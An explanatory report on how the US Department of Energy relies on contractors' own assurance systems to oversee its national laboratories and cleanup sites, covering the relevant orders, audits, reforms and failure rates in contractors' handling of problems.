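# Contractor assurance systems and the US Department of Energy's reliance on laboratory self-assessment

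## Who runs the Energy Department's laboratories and who checks them

The US Department of Energy (DOE) owns 17 national laboratories, along with nuclear weapons plants and old production sites that still need cleanup. It hires companies, universities and nonprofit organizations to run nearly all of them. A contractor assurance system is the set of processes a contractor uses to check its own performance, report problems, correct them and give DOE evidence that the work is safe and complies with the rules. DOE staff use that evidence to decide how closely to check the work themselves, so the department depends in part on what contractors report about their own failings. Some laws and proposals for artificial intelligence would similarly let AI developers vouch for their own compliance, and DOE has long experience with this kind of arrangement.

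### Public property, private operators

Ten of DOE's 17 laboratories belong to its Office of Science, which sponsors much of the department's basic research. Private organizations run all 17 except the National Energy Technology Laboratory, according to Wikipedia's *United States Department of Energy national laboratories*. They usually work under a management and operating contract, in which the government keeps the property and sets the objectives, while the contractor employs the staff and handles day-to-day operations. DOE is the only federal agency authorized to use such contracts, according to the Office of Science's *Office of Laboratory Policy*.

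The model dates from the Second World War. The Manhattan Engineer District, the Army organization that built the atomic bomb, used contractors to recruit scientists quickly, and Congress continued the arrangement in peacetime through the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, according to the DOE Office of Science's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts*. Stanford University has run what is now the SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory since 1962, and the Battelle Memorial Institute has run Pacific Northwest National Laboratory since 1965. Newer contracts can also last a long time. Iowa State University won a competition for Ames Laboratory in 2007 and received a five-year contract with 15 optional further terms. It earned all 15 and then received another five years without competition, which extends the contract to the end of 2031, according to the DOE Office of Science's *Management and Operating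 (M&O) Contracts*.

Operators' fees at the DOE Office of Science laboratories average less than 1% of operating budgets. The Office counts this low cost as an advantage of the model, along with the ability to replace a contractor without breaking up the laboratory.

Contractors also run the nuclear weapons complex. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a separately organized agency inside DOE, relies on management and operating contracts at eight laboratories and production plants, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress.

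### A department that regulates itself

DOE regulates nuclear and worker safety itself at most of its sites. GAO's *Department of Energy* (2002) explains that Congress has let DOE and its predecessors do this since 1946. By contrast, an independent agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), licenses and inspects commercial nuclear power plants and enforces the rules.

Until 1974, the Atomic Energy Commission both developed nuclear technology and regulated its civilian uses. Congress then gave civilian regulation to the new NRC and the development work, including weapons, to an agency that later became DOE. Defense nuclear facilities stayed outside the NRC's authority, according to DOE's *Nuclear Safety Regulatory Framework* (2012).

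Worker safety follows the same pattern. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces safety rules at most private American workplaces, but contractor employees at DOE's nuclear sites are generally exempt from its authority because DOE regulates their safety itself. According to OSHA's *Department of Energy (DOE) and Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)*, the contractors must still follow OSHA's standards, with certain exceptions, and meet some extra DOE requirements. DOE, rather than OSHA, inspects the worksites and decides whether to issue a penalty or cut a payment.

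OSHA or a state agency, rather than DOE, regulates worker safety on property that DOE has leased or sold to a private business that does no work for the department, and at sites not covered by the Atomic Energy Act, such as fossil energy laboratories. The NRC also licenses a few DOE facilities.

DOE considered giving up self-regulation in the early 1990s but concluded, after much study, that outside regulation would cost more than it was worth. GAO disagreed, arguing that outside agencies would regulate more cost-effectively because they had greater independence, national standards and enforcement powers. Congress then told DOE to plan a transfer of its science laboratories to outside regulators. DOE delivered the plan a month late, and a congressional committee called it "grossly inadequate", as GAO's *Department of Energy* (2003) recounts. The transfer never became general policy, and DOE's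 *Independent Oversight Program* (2026), an order issued in August 2026, still describes the department as "a self-regulating agency". DOE is therefore site owner, customer and safety regulator at once, so it matters a good deal which part of the department does the checking.

### The chain of checks

The contractor comes first. Its managers and assurance staff review the work, and its employees report what goes wrong.

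The field office comes next. Its DOE employees work at or near the site and oversee the contractor day to day. They inspect facilities, watch work in progress, read the contractor's reports and sit in on its safety meetings. According to GAO's *DOE Contracting* (2026), an audit of assurance systems at three cleanup contracts, field offices have primary responsibility for this oversight because they know the site's hazards best.

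The field office reports to a headquarters program office, the branch of DOE whose mission the site serves. This is the Office of Science for ten of the laboratories and the Office of Environmental Management for most cleanup work. A program office mainly oversees its field offices, and it reviews contractors directly to the extent needed to judge whether a field office is doing its job.

DOE calls this federal part of the chain line management. It runs from the Secretary of Energy through the program offices to the field managers, and the same people are responsible for getting the work done. Field managers who halt a job over a safety concern also delay a project on which their superiors will judge them. Still, one argument for the arrangement is that the people in the line know the work and have the authority to stop it.

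The Office of Enterprise Assessments is at headquarters but outside line management. It evaluates safety and security across the department, but it is not responsible for the work and cannot make policy. DOE's *Implementation of Department of Energy Oversight Policy* (2011), usually cited as Order 226.1B, reserves the term "independent oversight" for headquarters organizations in this position. The office is independent of the programs it evaluates, but it is still part of DOE, and a dispute over its findings can go up to the Deputy Secretary, who is also part of line management.

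Three more bodies stand apart from both the program offices and Enterprise Assessments:

- The Office of Inspector General is DOE's internal auditor and investigator of fraud, waste and abuse. It also publishes a yearly account of the department's biggest problems, such as DOE Office of Inspector General's *Management Challenges at the Department of Energy* (2024). The contract for Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory, includes DOE's orders on reporting fraud to this office and cooperating with it.
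- GAO works for Congress and examines how the whole government spends public money, DOE included.
- The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is a federal body outside DOE that oversees the department's protection of public health and safety at defense nuclear facilities.

The Safety Board oversees only defense facilities, so it is no substitute for a general nuclear regulator. It also does not always get the information it requests. In the summer of 2026, its chair told Congress that it could not get unredacted reports, schedules of highly hazardous activities or operational databases (Neugeboren, 2026, *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*).

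### An example: the missing dosimeter

A contractor assurance system includes planned reviews of the contractor's own work, incident reports, employee hotlines, performance measures and a process for tracking problems until someone fixes them. It usually includes software as well. GAO treats the system as a kind of internal control, the auditors' term for procedures an organization sets up to keep its operations in order. The system is expected to provide "reasonable assurance", which is less than a guarantee.

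In a hypothetical case, a technician at a DOE laboratory leaves their dosimeter, a small badge that records the wearer's radiation dose, in a desk drawer and enters a room where the rules require one. A colleague notices after twenty minutes, and they both leave and tell their supervisor.

The supervisor enters the event in the laboratory's issues management system, which records problems and tracks their correction. The laboratory then ranks the event by significance. If it ranks the event as minor, it may remind the technician of the rule and close the entry. If it ranks the event as significant, Order 226.1B requires the contractor to analyze the causes and correct them, and requires qualified people to check later that the correction has worked. The analysis might find, for example, that people forget their badges when they arrive by one door because the badge rack is on the other side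 of the building.

DOE can learn about the badge in several ways. Berkeley Lab's safety manual, for instance, commits the laboratory to compare such events with DOE's criteria for reportable occurrences, and to notify the department and file a report if an event meets them. One forgotten badge with no sign of a dose might not qualify. Order 226.1B also requires contractors to keep their assurance data readily available to DOE, so a field office employee may read the entry or attend the meeting where managers discuss it. If the same thing keeps happening, it should also appear in the contractor's trend analysis. If the lesson about the badge rack could help other sites avoid an incident, DOE's (2026) order on operating experience requires the contractor to share it through a department-wide database.

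Nearly all of these routes begin with a record the contractor wrote. Unless a field office employee happens to walk past the room, DOE knows about the badge only because the colleague spoke up and the supervisor made an entry. The rank the contractor chose determines how much analysis there is for DOE to read.

Even when a contractor reports problems, headquarters may not learn of them. Idaho Environmental Coalition, a cleanup contractor at the Idaho National Laboratory site, recorded 15 radiological events between June 2024 and February 2025. Some involved workers who lacked dosimeters or did not keep to radiological boundaries. The contractor reported the events to a noncompliance tracking system, and field office officials said they included them in a quarterly report sent to headquarters. Yet GAO found that headquarters officials at the Office of Environmental Management were unaware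 of the recurring problem.

The orders that govern this oversight are changing. A DOE order binds a contractor only once the contract includes it, and contracts differ. Fermilab's contract dropped Order 226.1B in August 2025 and the department's general order on occurrence reporting a year later. These changes alone do not show that the laboratory has stopped doing what either order required. DOE's Office of Nuclear Energy has written its own versions of both orders for the sites under it, in DOE's *Implementation of Department of Energy Oversight Policy* (2025) and *Office of Nuclear Energy Occurrence Reporting and Processing of Operations Information* (2025).

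A wider revision followed on August 13, 2026. It revised or cancelled about 58 directives, 34 of which appear in the contract for Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, according to Berkeley Lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026). The laboratory has assigned its Institutional Contractor Assurance Office to update its policies to match. DOE's *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026) presents the revision as a way to free scientists from outdated and duplicative requirements while keeping safety standards rigorous. Laboratories may no longer all work under the same text.

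### Laboratory operators and cleanup contractors

The contractor that runs a national laboratory can share its site with a cleanup contractor, which demolishes old buildings, treats radioactive waste and cleans up soil and groundwater after decades of weapons production and nuclear research. At Idaho and Los Alamos, the cleanup contractor works on the laboratory's grounds but has its own contract with the Office of Environmental Management and its own assurance system.

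The three contracts in GAO's 2026 audit are all cleanup contracts, and GAO did not choose them as a representative sample. Idaho Environmental Coalition held one worth about $6.4 billion as of November 2024. Newport News Nuclear BWXT-Los Alamos (N3B) held one worth about $2.1 billion. Central Plateau Cleanup Company held the third, worth $10 billion, at Hanford, a former plutonium production site in Washington State that is not a national laboratory. When GAO reports a failing "at Los Alamos", the failing is N3B's or the local cleanup field office's, not the laboratory operator's. The DOE Office of Environmental Management, which is responsible for cleanup, notes that it also sponsors one laboratory, Savannah River.

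The department's reliance on contractors is easiest to see in its cleanup program. The Office of Environmental Management is responsible for 15 sites and spends about 95% of its $8 billion annual budget on contracts. The office had 856 staff at the end of fiscal year 2025, down from 1,272 two years earlier. Its contractors employ more than 25,000 people, or about 29 for every federal employee. The office estimates that the remaining work could last until 2100 and cost between $641 billion and $840 billion.

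DOE's management of its contractors has been on GAO's High-Risk List since 1990. The list covers the parts of the federal government that GAO considers most vulnerable to fraud, waste, abuse and mismanagement, and GAO's *High-Risk Series* (2025) lists 37 of them. DOE's listing is weak evidence about assurance systems because it reflects concern about money and project management as much as safety. It is also less informative about the Office of Science and its ten laboratories, which GAO did not mention in July 2026 when it described the listed area as acquisition and program management at NNSA and the Office of Environmental Management.

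## Why the department relies on contractors' own assurance

DOE's present approach dates from 2002, when its leaders set out to improve contractors' work and streamline federal oversight. That April, an under secretary outlined changes for the Office of Science. The office would rely mainly on ordinary laws and national standards, and outside experts would certify contractors' management systems. Federal staff would move away from checking work against individual requirements and instead review how well each contractor found and corrected its own problems. NNSA announced a similar plan that December for lower-risk activities such as business operations. In 2003 the Secretary of Energy told the rest of the department to follow, according to GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2014).

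### From "transactional" to systems-based oversight

The Department of Energy (2003) proposed in a draft policy to move from "transactional" oversight, in which federal staff check the work itself against the rules, to a "systems-based" approach, in which they check how the contractor checks its own work. At a site with 200 cranes that need a yearly inspection, for example, a federal employee using the transactional approach would check the inspection records for some of the cranes. Under the systems-based approach, the employee would check whether the contractor's own reviews catch overdue cranes and whether someone then inspects them.

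Self-assessment was the "keystone" of the draft policy, provided it was "critical and honest". From the outset, DOE proposed that federal managers use inspections and walkthroughs to test whether a contractor's self-assessment was valid, and that independent reviewers add another check.

DOE set out principles in Policy 226.1 in June 2005 and turned them into duties in Order 226.1 that September. Under the order, contractors had to set up comprehensive assurance systems, and DOE's contracting officers had six months to write this requirement into contracts. Headquarters had to approve a description of each system and review it every year, unless it delegated that job to the field office. The order covered security, emergency management and business operations as well as safety, and required extra rigor in high-hazard nuclear work. DOE sent it to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board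 as proof that it had kept a commitment, so this first version was partly a tightening of the rules.

The July 2007 revision, Order 226.1A, required a contractor's system to have specific components. DOE loosened those requirements in April 2011 with Order 226.1B. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2012) reports that contractors could then develop their own systems as long as these could generally provide assurance that work was safe.

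NNSA also wrote its own rules. In October 2008, NNSA (2008) told its sites to combine contractors' self-assurance with "focused Federal oversight", partly to use staff and budgets efficiently. NNSA's *NAP-21, Transformational Governance and Oversight* (2011), a policy issued in February 2011 for all its sites, went further. It told federal staff to concentrate on higher-risk activities such as security and to rely more on contractors' systems for the rest. That year NNSA also directed its contractors to set up assurance systems that it could use for oversight, according to GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2015).

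The approach soon had problems. In 2011 NNSA put the assurance systems at three sites through a process it called affirmation. One of the sites was the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee, where trespassers broke in in July 2012. NNSA then put some of its plans on hold. In *NNSA's Vision Line Oversight & Utilization of CAS*, NNSA official Liddle (2014) listed among the lessons that people inside and outside the agency had "badly misunderstood" the approach. Another official told GAO that NNSA now wanted assurance systems to enable federal oversight rather than replace it.

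The next department-wide change came in August 2016, when the Department of Energy issued Policy 226.2, *Policy for Federal Oversight and Contractor Assurance Systems* (2016). The policy extended assurance systems to business and financial matters, although the 2005 order had already covered business operations. It also gave a larger role to contractors' parent companies, which were to use the systems to judge their subsidiaries' performance. NNSA issued a new site governance directive three days later. NNSA (2019) explained that, under this directive, the scope of federal oversight narrows as a contractor demonstrates stronger management.

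The Office of Nuclear Energy, which sponsors Idaho National Laboratory, received a separate policy in August 2025. The Department of Energy's *Policy for Federal Oversight and Contractor Assurance Systems* (2025) repeats most of the 2016 text but limits assurance systems to functions that affect the protection of workers, the public and the environment. The accompanying order is broader, because DOE still tells these contractors to monitor their compliance with business and financial requirements. A contractor "should" submit a description of its system for DOE to review, which is much weaker than the yearly approval of 2005. The office has only 14 days to decide on an exemption request.

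### The case for reliance

Some reliance is unavoidable because the cleanup program has about 29 contractor employees for every federal one. Federal staff cannot watch every job, so they must choose which work to oversee most closely. If a contractor can reliably oversee its own office purchasing and routine maintenance, DOE's engineers can spend more time on plutonium. GAO noted in August 2026 that the Office of Environmental Management's policy is still to use assurance system results to inform and optimize its oversight.

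Contractors also know the work best. The people who run an accelerator every day know which alarms go off for no reason and which procedures nobody can follow as written, while a visiting inspector may miss both. Self-assessment also keeps responsibility for finding problems with the people who can fix them, instead of leaving part of the contractor's job to federal inspectors.

A contractor's system can also cover more equipment than an inspector can. An inspector might check ten cranes, while the system can track all 200 on a site throughout the year. If the system works, the contractor's managers, its parent company and DOE can all use its records. A federal employee who finds that the system misses overdue inspections has found a fault that could affect every crane on the site.

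Finally, laboratories complain that overlapping inspections take time from research. In May 2011 senior managers at the national laboratories listed the 18 DOE policies and practices they found most burdensome, four of which concerned safety. They objected to a "piling on" of audits without clear priorities, unnecessary worker safety requirements, directives that added no value and excessive reporting. GAO testified in 2012 that laboratory officials were concerned that federal oversight was excessive.

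The evidence behind this last complaint was thin. The laboratory official who led the 2011 study could not give GAO a specific example of a burdensome safety requirement, or explain how such requirements affected productivity or costs. NNSA had looked into similar complaints that April and found that its nuclear safety requirements did not unduly burden contractors. Senior contractor managers told NNSA that the requirements were a sound framework for running nuclear facilities safely. They objected that DOE had not communicated the requirements clearly, so sites applied them unevenly.

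The other arguments are stronger, but they all depend on the 2003 draft's condition that self-assessment be critical and honest. A contractor's knowledge of its hazards helps DOE only if the contractor looks for problems and reports them.

### The Kansas City pilot

NNSA's clearest test of reduced oversight took place at the Kansas City Plant in Missouri, which makes electronic and other nonnuclear parts for nuclear weapons. In 2006 the NNSA Administrator thought reform was moving too slowly and chose the plant to go first. The new arrangement took effect in 2007.

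The plant replaced many DOE requirements with industry or site-specific standards. For example, it adopted an international quality standard that private manufacturers use, and it closed its own fire department and relied on the city's. By the contractor's count, the number of operating requirements had fallen from 160 to 71 by 2009. By the time of GAO's 2014 audit, a board of federal and contractor staff had rejected 235 of the 370 new directives it screened, usually because they did not apply to a nonnuclear site or because the plant's own standards already covered them.

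Federal staff stopped checking every contractor activity for compliance. They kept a close watch on high-risk areas such as safety and security, and monitored the contractor's systems and data for everything else. The field office relied more on reviews by Honeywell, the contractor's parent company, and by outside groups such as the foundation that runs Missouri's state quality award. It also gained the power to reject findings from external audits, although an official told GAO it had never done so.

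The best-known savings figure comes from a January 2008 study by the consultants J.W. Bibler & Associates, who put the total for fiscal year 2007 at nearly $14 million, or about 3% of the plant's budget of roughly $434 million. GAO's audit says in some places that the contractor commissioned the study and in another that the field office did. Both were running the pilot, so both had a stake in the result. According to a field office official, nobody had repeated the analysis by 2014, so the figure covers only the first year.

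Only $936,000 of the $14 million in savings, about 7%, came from the field office's own staffing, which fell by eight full-time positions as people left. The study attributed the whole sum "directly or indirectly" to reforms that included new standards and incentives as well as lighter oversight. The total is therefore a poor estimate of what DOE saves by relying on a contractor's assurance system.

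DOE's independent oversight office reviewed the pilot in March 2008 and thought the pilot could provide sufficient federal oversight at lower cost. It also found that staff shortages had kept the field office from completing a significant share of its scheduled security reviews in fiscal year 2007, the same year the eight positions disappeared. Some of the saving may have come from leaving undone federal work that the field office still meant to do.

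The plant was also an easy place to try this. It had no nuclear facilities in DOE's three hazard categories, while Y-12 had 33 and Los Alamos had 13. Its work resembled commercial aerospace manufacturing. One parent company had run it for decades, and its managers got along well with the field office. Most other NNSA sites were run by groups of companies, and in 2012 the National Research Council found that trust between NNSA and its three weapons laboratories had eroded. NNSA nevertheless told Sandia National Laboratories and the Nevada Test Site in 2010 to try similar reforms for their nonnuclear activities. After the Y-12 break-in, Congress ordered a feasibility study before any further expansion.

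### Fewer directives, no baseline

DOE tried something similar across the department in March 2010. The Deputy Secretary announced that burdensome safety requirements were holding back work and that cutting them would measurably increase productivity. DOE then cut its safety directives from 80 to 42.

The review was careful in some ways. Officials went line by line through the directives they kept and traced why each requirement existed. They kept a 2006 directive on sharing lessons from operations, for instance, which DOE had written partly in response to the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*. They removed 61 of the 245 requirements in the quality assurance directive because other directives covered the same ground. Teams of managers then looked for unintended consequences, and the Safety Board commented on the drafts. DOE did not consult the public or agencies with similar expertise,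 such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

Some changes had a plausible benefit. DOE had required a rigorous federal review before any nuclear facility restarted, even after routine maintenance. It limited that review to riskier cases, such as the first start of a new plant, and left routine restarts to the contractor. Two DOE safety officials told GAO that this would free federal staff for higher-risk work.

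Nobody could tell how large such benefits were, because DOE had neither measured what the old requirements cost nor estimated the savings. By the time of GAO's audit, it had only begun an initial study of how changes to selected directives had affected work, schedules and costs. It counted the directives it eliminated, although its own 1996 guidance warned against turning performance measures into numerical quotas. The changes also cost money at first. Officials at Hanford estimated that the analysis needed to add each revised directive to a contract would cost $20,000 to $50,000. DOE and contractor officials there had seen no change in safety performance and expected none.

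GAO recommended that DOE analyze the costs and benefits of the reform. DOE agreed, but said it had significant concerns about the accuracy of GAO's findings. GAO stood by them. Without a baseline, DOE could not show that the cuts had worked, though this does not mean that they failed or made sites less safe.

### The Office of Science's better record

The Office of Science has the best claim to more freedom. GAO took it off the High-Risk List in 2009 because its projects were doing better. In 2013 GAO narrowed the DOE listing again, to cover only contracts and major projects worth at least $750 million at NNSA and the Office of Environmental Management. GAO's *Department of Energy's Contract Management for the National Nuclear Security Administration* attributes the narrower focus to better oversight of smaller projects and of Office of Science projects.

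This is good evidence that the office can manage construction but weaker evidence for self-assessment, because independent checks contributed to the success. In 2008 GAO found that more frequent peer reviews by experts from outside the project team had helped the office catch problems before they affected cost, schedule or technical goals. DOE is now considering cutting back on such reviews.

### Laboratory directors as project approvers

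In March 2025 Secretary of Energy Chris Wright ordered changes to how DOE approves construction projects at its contractor-run laboratories. His memorandum (Wright, 2025) raised the limit for delegated authority from $50 million to $300 million. It drew on ideas that DOE had requested from all 17 laboratory directors, according to *DOE eases regulation of national laboratories* (Zhang, 2025). Wright also directed DOE to require fewer independent reviews for projects costing up to $1 billion.

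Senior federal officials normally approve DOE projects at several points, including the choice of a preferred option, the start of construction and completion. In April 2025 the Office of Science transferred this authority for 20 projects at nine laboratories to the laboratory directors, who work for the contractors. Its officials said the federal step was duplicative because the directors already reviewed and approved the same documents. The documents may well be the same, but the federal step required approval from someone who did not work for the contractor.

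GAO's *DOE Project Streamlining* reported in July 2026 that NNSA, unlike another part of the department, kept project approval with federal officials. NNSA's lawyers had advised that approving projects involves "inherently governmental functions", which it cannot delegate to people outside the government.

The Office of Science kept federal approval for eight other projects below the $300 million limit, for reasons that included staff shortages at the laboratory, poor project performance and nuclear hazards. By January 2026, 15 of the 20 delegated projects had started construction and one was complete, so most needed only the final approval.

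GAO concluded that it was too early to judge the results. Delegation might save time and money, but it could also reduce federal oversight, and with fewer independent reviews DOE might learn of problems later. The Office of Science had not estimated the savings and had no plan to. GAO asked DOE and NNSA to set specific goals and measures, and DOE agreed. GAO had made a similar request in 2012, when it asked DOE to weigh costs and benefits.

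DOE has promised to compare streamlined projects with traditional ones of similar scope and complexity by September 30, 2027. That would be better evidence than it has had before, but DOE's outline of the comparison, which covers combined approvals and reviews tailored to a project's risks, does not mention the delegation to laboratory directors. If DOE includes the delegated projects, they may look good partly because the Office of Science chose not to delegate some of the troubled ones.

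### The August 2026 directives initiative

DOE revised or cancelled the directives in August 2026 as part of a larger effort, first known as Project Velocity and now called the Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative. The effort dates to an October 2025 memo, according to a trade press report reposted by the Los Alamos Study Group, a nuclear watchdog. NNSA wanted to speed up its weapons modernization programs, including the production of plutonium cores for warheads.

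The directors of Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, two of the nuclear weapons laboratories, argued for the project in public. The watchdog group Tri-Valley CAREs summarizes their case in *DOE Moving Forward with Project Velocity*. The directors said that DOE usually writes rules after particular incidents, and that these rules are hard to remove even when people find them burdensome. They said earlier reforms had gone after "low hanging fruit", while this one would review about 80 orders systematically. Their point that rules pile up is fair, but a rule that followed an accident may also preserve what people learned from it, which is why the officials in 2010 traced where each requirement had come from.

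DOE said in its announcement that it had worked with laboratory leaders and subject matter experts, and that the changes built on more than three decades of recommendations from Congress, GAO, the National Academies and others who had found unnecessary complexity in its directives. The announcement contains no estimate of the money or working hours the changes will save.

The number of directives is uncertain. Berkeley Lab (2026) counts about 58, while Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur count 50, made up of 46 revised and four cancelled. Neither source explains the difference.

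Murray and Kaptur are the senior Democrats on the subcommittees that write DOE's budget, and had already asked GAO to examine the 2025 changes to project approval. On November 20, 2026, they asked DOE's acting Inspector General, Sarah Nelson, to investigate the directives initiative, in a letter on the website of the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026). They fear that it weakens safety protections and eliminates standardized reporting of occurrences and injuries, along with formal ways to resolve disputes. They put four sets of questions to her:

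- Whom did DOE consult, and did contractors propose or draft any of the new language?
- What safety assessments or risk analyses did DOE carry out beforehand, and was cutting costs the main reason for the changes?
- Do the changes weaken DOE's ability to oversee contractors independently?
- Will DOE find it harder to notice cost overruns, delays, worker exposures and other risks early?

The question about reporting standards matters most for assurance systems. If sites record incidents differently, DOE will find it harder to compare contractors or spot a problem that several sites share. Systems-based oversight needs comparable records more than transactional oversight does, because federal staff see less of the work themselves.

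Murray and Kaptur asked for a briefing within 30 days on the scope and timing of a review. The Inspector General does not appear to have replied publicly as of early December 2026.

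## What a contractor assurance system must contain and how it handles a problem

Contractors may design their own assurance systems, but each system must include the six elements listed in the Contractor Requirements Document, a three-page attachment to DOE Order 226.1B. The system must also cover subcontractors, because the contractor is responsible for all work under the contract.

Most of the evidence on how these systems fail comes from a study of nine contractors by the Department of Energy's Office of Enterprise Assessments (Department of Energy, 2024) and a 2026 GAO audit that examined three cleanup contractors.

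### The six required elements

1. A way to check the assurance system itself. This should produce evidence that, for example, staff rank problems correctly. Six of the nine contractors in the Department of Energy study did not check their ranking, and they repeatedly ranked some serious problems too low.
2. Self-assessment. The contractor reviews its own work according to a plan that covers the activities with the worst possible consequences, and this produces a list of findings. A target for the number of reviews could encourage many shallow ones, as cleanup officials warned GAO.
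3. Issues management. This produces a record of each problem, with its rank, its cause and what the contractor did about it. It can fail at any step between the first entry and the closing of the record.
4. Communication with the contracting officer, the DOE official who administers the contract. DOE gets reports and electronic access to assurance data, but the access is of little use if entries are late. Two contractors let draft entries sit for up to a year.
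5. Feedback and improvement. Employees raise concerns through hotlines, suggestion forms and unions, and the contractor collects lessons from past work. This fails if workers cannot easily report anything. At one site they needed several days of software training before they could enter a problem.
6. Metrics and targets, including comparisons with other contractors, industry and research institutions. These should tell managers whether performance is improving, but a badly chosen number can hide the worst problems.

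Average age is one such number. If a contractor has 99 open problems that are a month old and one that is ten years old, the average age is about two months, which looks healthy. Counting overdue tasks is not much better if managers can move the due date. Five of the nine contractors used one of these two measures to judge whether they were dealing with problems on time.

A contractor can use outside audits, peer reviews and certificates to check its system, but under Order 226.1B they may "complement, but not replace" internal assurance. This makes sense because an auditor who visits once a year cannot deal with a problem that appears a week later.

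DOE has to approve only the initial description of the system, which a contractor typically submits within 60 to 180 days of winning the contract, according to GAO. The contractor must then tell the contracting officer about significant changes before making them, but the order does not require DOE to approve them. DOE must still assess whether the system works.

DOE also approves each contractor's quality assurance program, which sets out how the contractor will meet DOE's quality rules, but approval does not ensure that anyone follows the program. The Department of Energy study found that at six of the nine contractors, the program did not match the procedures staff used. One program said the contractor would find the causes of problems, but the procedure did not require this for less significant problems. Neither the contractors nor their field offices had noticed these inconsistencies.

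### The Berkeley Lab clause

The Office of Science generally sets its requirements through a contract clause instead of the order. One version is clause H.30 in *Contract Clauses*, part of the University of California's contract to run Berkeley Lab. The clause lists ten attributes, including self-assessment, metrics, feedback and electronic access for the contracting officer. Most of the ten overlap with the order's six elements.

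The main difference is that the order places the duty on the contractor in general, while H.30 requires the contractor's board of directors, or an equivalent corporate body, to execute the system. This is presumably meant to involve people above the laboratory's day-to-day managers. At Berkeley, however, another clause defines the "Board of Directors" as the "LBNL Contract Assurance Council", so the duty does not fall directly to the university's Board of Regents.

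H.30 is also less specific about how the university must handle a problem. It requires the university to find and correct negative trends before they become significant, but does not spell out the analysis, correction and follow-up that the order requires for serious findings. It lists outside audits and certification as ways to check the system, but omits the order's warning that they cannot replace internal assurance. Under a neighboring clause, DOE's routine oversight will take place "at the systems level", and H.30 lets the government change its oversight depending on whether the contracting officer decides that the assurance system is working.

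The Department of Energy study criticized the Office of Science clause in the Oak Ridge National Laboratory contract for not requiring the contractor to correct problems on time, and recommended adding that requirement. Yet UT-Battelle, which runs the laboratory, had dealt with nearly all of the reviewed problems on time. This is only one laboratory, but its record suggests that good management can make up for a weak clause.

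### What remains at Fermilab

Fermilab's list of directives gives no reason for the removal of Order 226.1B from its contract in August 2025.

The most likely explanation is that the order duplicated a contract clause. The Office of Science normally uses such a clause, and Order 226.1B lets contracting officers use equivalent clauses instead of its attachment. The previous operator's contract, published by Fermilab (2022), had a clause called "Contractor Assurance System". If the current operator's contract has a similar clause, the operator must still run an assurance system, though perhaps under less detailed rules for serious problems. Otherwise, its duties to check its own work would come from more general requirements.

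Several of those requirements remain. The list still includes DOE's orders on quality assurance, employee concerns, independent oversight and integrated safety management (DOE's approach to building safety into work planning). Fermilab's *Prime Contract No. 89243024CSC000002* (2025), in the version that took effect with the removal, still makes the operator responsible for quality control. It also calls for a "systems-based approach" that relies more on recognized experts and other independent reviewers.

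### A study of 3,898 problems

The Department of Energy study is the best evidence on issues management, partly because it covers laboratory operators as well as cleanup contractors. The study's nine contractors all managed high-hazard nuclear facilities. Four ran national laboratories: Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore, Idaho and Oak Ridge. Two worked at Hanford, and the other three worked at the Y-12 weapons plant, the Nevada National Security Site and Savannah River.

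Between fiscal years 2019 and 2023, teams of specialists reviewed 3,898 problems. At least two members of a core team took part in each assessment to keep the approach consistent. According to a presentation published by EFCOG, an association of more than 140 companies that support DOE's work, the teams examined each problem's corrective actions, follow-up reviews and closing documents. They also examined the meetings where contractors ranked problems and reviewed their causes, and the checks that contractors and field offices had made themselves.

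The teams counted a problem as inadequately managed if the contractor's handling of it did not meet any of the following:

- a DOE directive in the contract
- the contractor's DOE-approved quality assurance program
- an industry standard the contractor had committed to in that program
- the contractor's own procedures.

By this test, the contractors mishandled 1,024 problems, or 26%. The rate for individual contractors ranged from 7% to 56%. Some of these failures concerned documentation, but many left workers or nuclear facilities less protected.

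The 26% is only a rough estimate for the whole department, because the teams took representative samples within particular kinds of work and did not examine the same kinds everywhere. The rate was 71% for emergency management, where all the problems came from Idaho National Laboratory, and 65% for fire protection, where they all came from Lawrence Livermore. Without these two groups, the overall figure would be about 23%. The rate was 16% for engineering and 11% for maintenance.

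The sample also included only problems that contractors had recorded, so the percentages leave out those that workers never reported, which may be the most worrying kind.

The Department of Energy study shows where the handling of problems went wrong for two kinds of work with above-average failure rates. These were "conduct of operations", meaning how staff run nuclear facilities from day to day, and hazardous energy control, which includes cutting off a machine's power before someone repairs it.

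| Where the handling failed | Conduct of operations (992 problems, six contractors) | Hazardous energy control (195 problems, two contractors) |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the problem | 5% | 7% |
| Ranking it | 17% | 9% |
| Resolving it, including finding causes | 30% | 9% |
| Acting on time | 6% | 12% |
| Documenting the closure | 6% | 5% |
| At least one of these | 36% | 37% |

The rows add up to more than the totals because a contractor could mishandle one problem in several ways.

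### Recording the problem

One case from the study shows how failures can build on each other. An object fell at a DOE site and could have killed someone. The contractor recorded this near miss, but many other problems are not recorded.

Each of the nine contractors recorded between 1,000 and 2,100 problems a year and found about 80% or more of them itself. The assessors took this as a sign that the contractors were willing to identify problems. However, a typical commercial nuclear power plant with 600 to 1,000 staff records about 12,000 problems a year, because its staff enter even small handwritten changes to work instructions.

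A change in the number of entries is hard to interpret. Central Plateau Cleanup Company, the Hanford contractor in the GAO audit, identified 2,734 problems in fiscal year 2024 and 1,908 in fiscal year 2025. The 30% drop could mean that the site had fewer problems or that people reported fewer of them.

The people doing the work often see a problem first, but at five of the nine contractors they identified only a small share of the recorded problems. Three contractors gave these workers little or no training or written direction on how to record a problem, and the workers identified less than 5% of the problems recorded there. Three contractors let only designated staff record problems, so those staff could filter out concerns without proper review.

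Some of these obstacles are easy to remove. Washington River Protection Solutions, one of the Hanford contractors in the Department of Energy study, rewards employees for a "Good Catch". If the employee asks, the manager responsible for the problem must contact them within seven days. The assessors credited these practices with getting workers to identify more problems than workers at other sites did.

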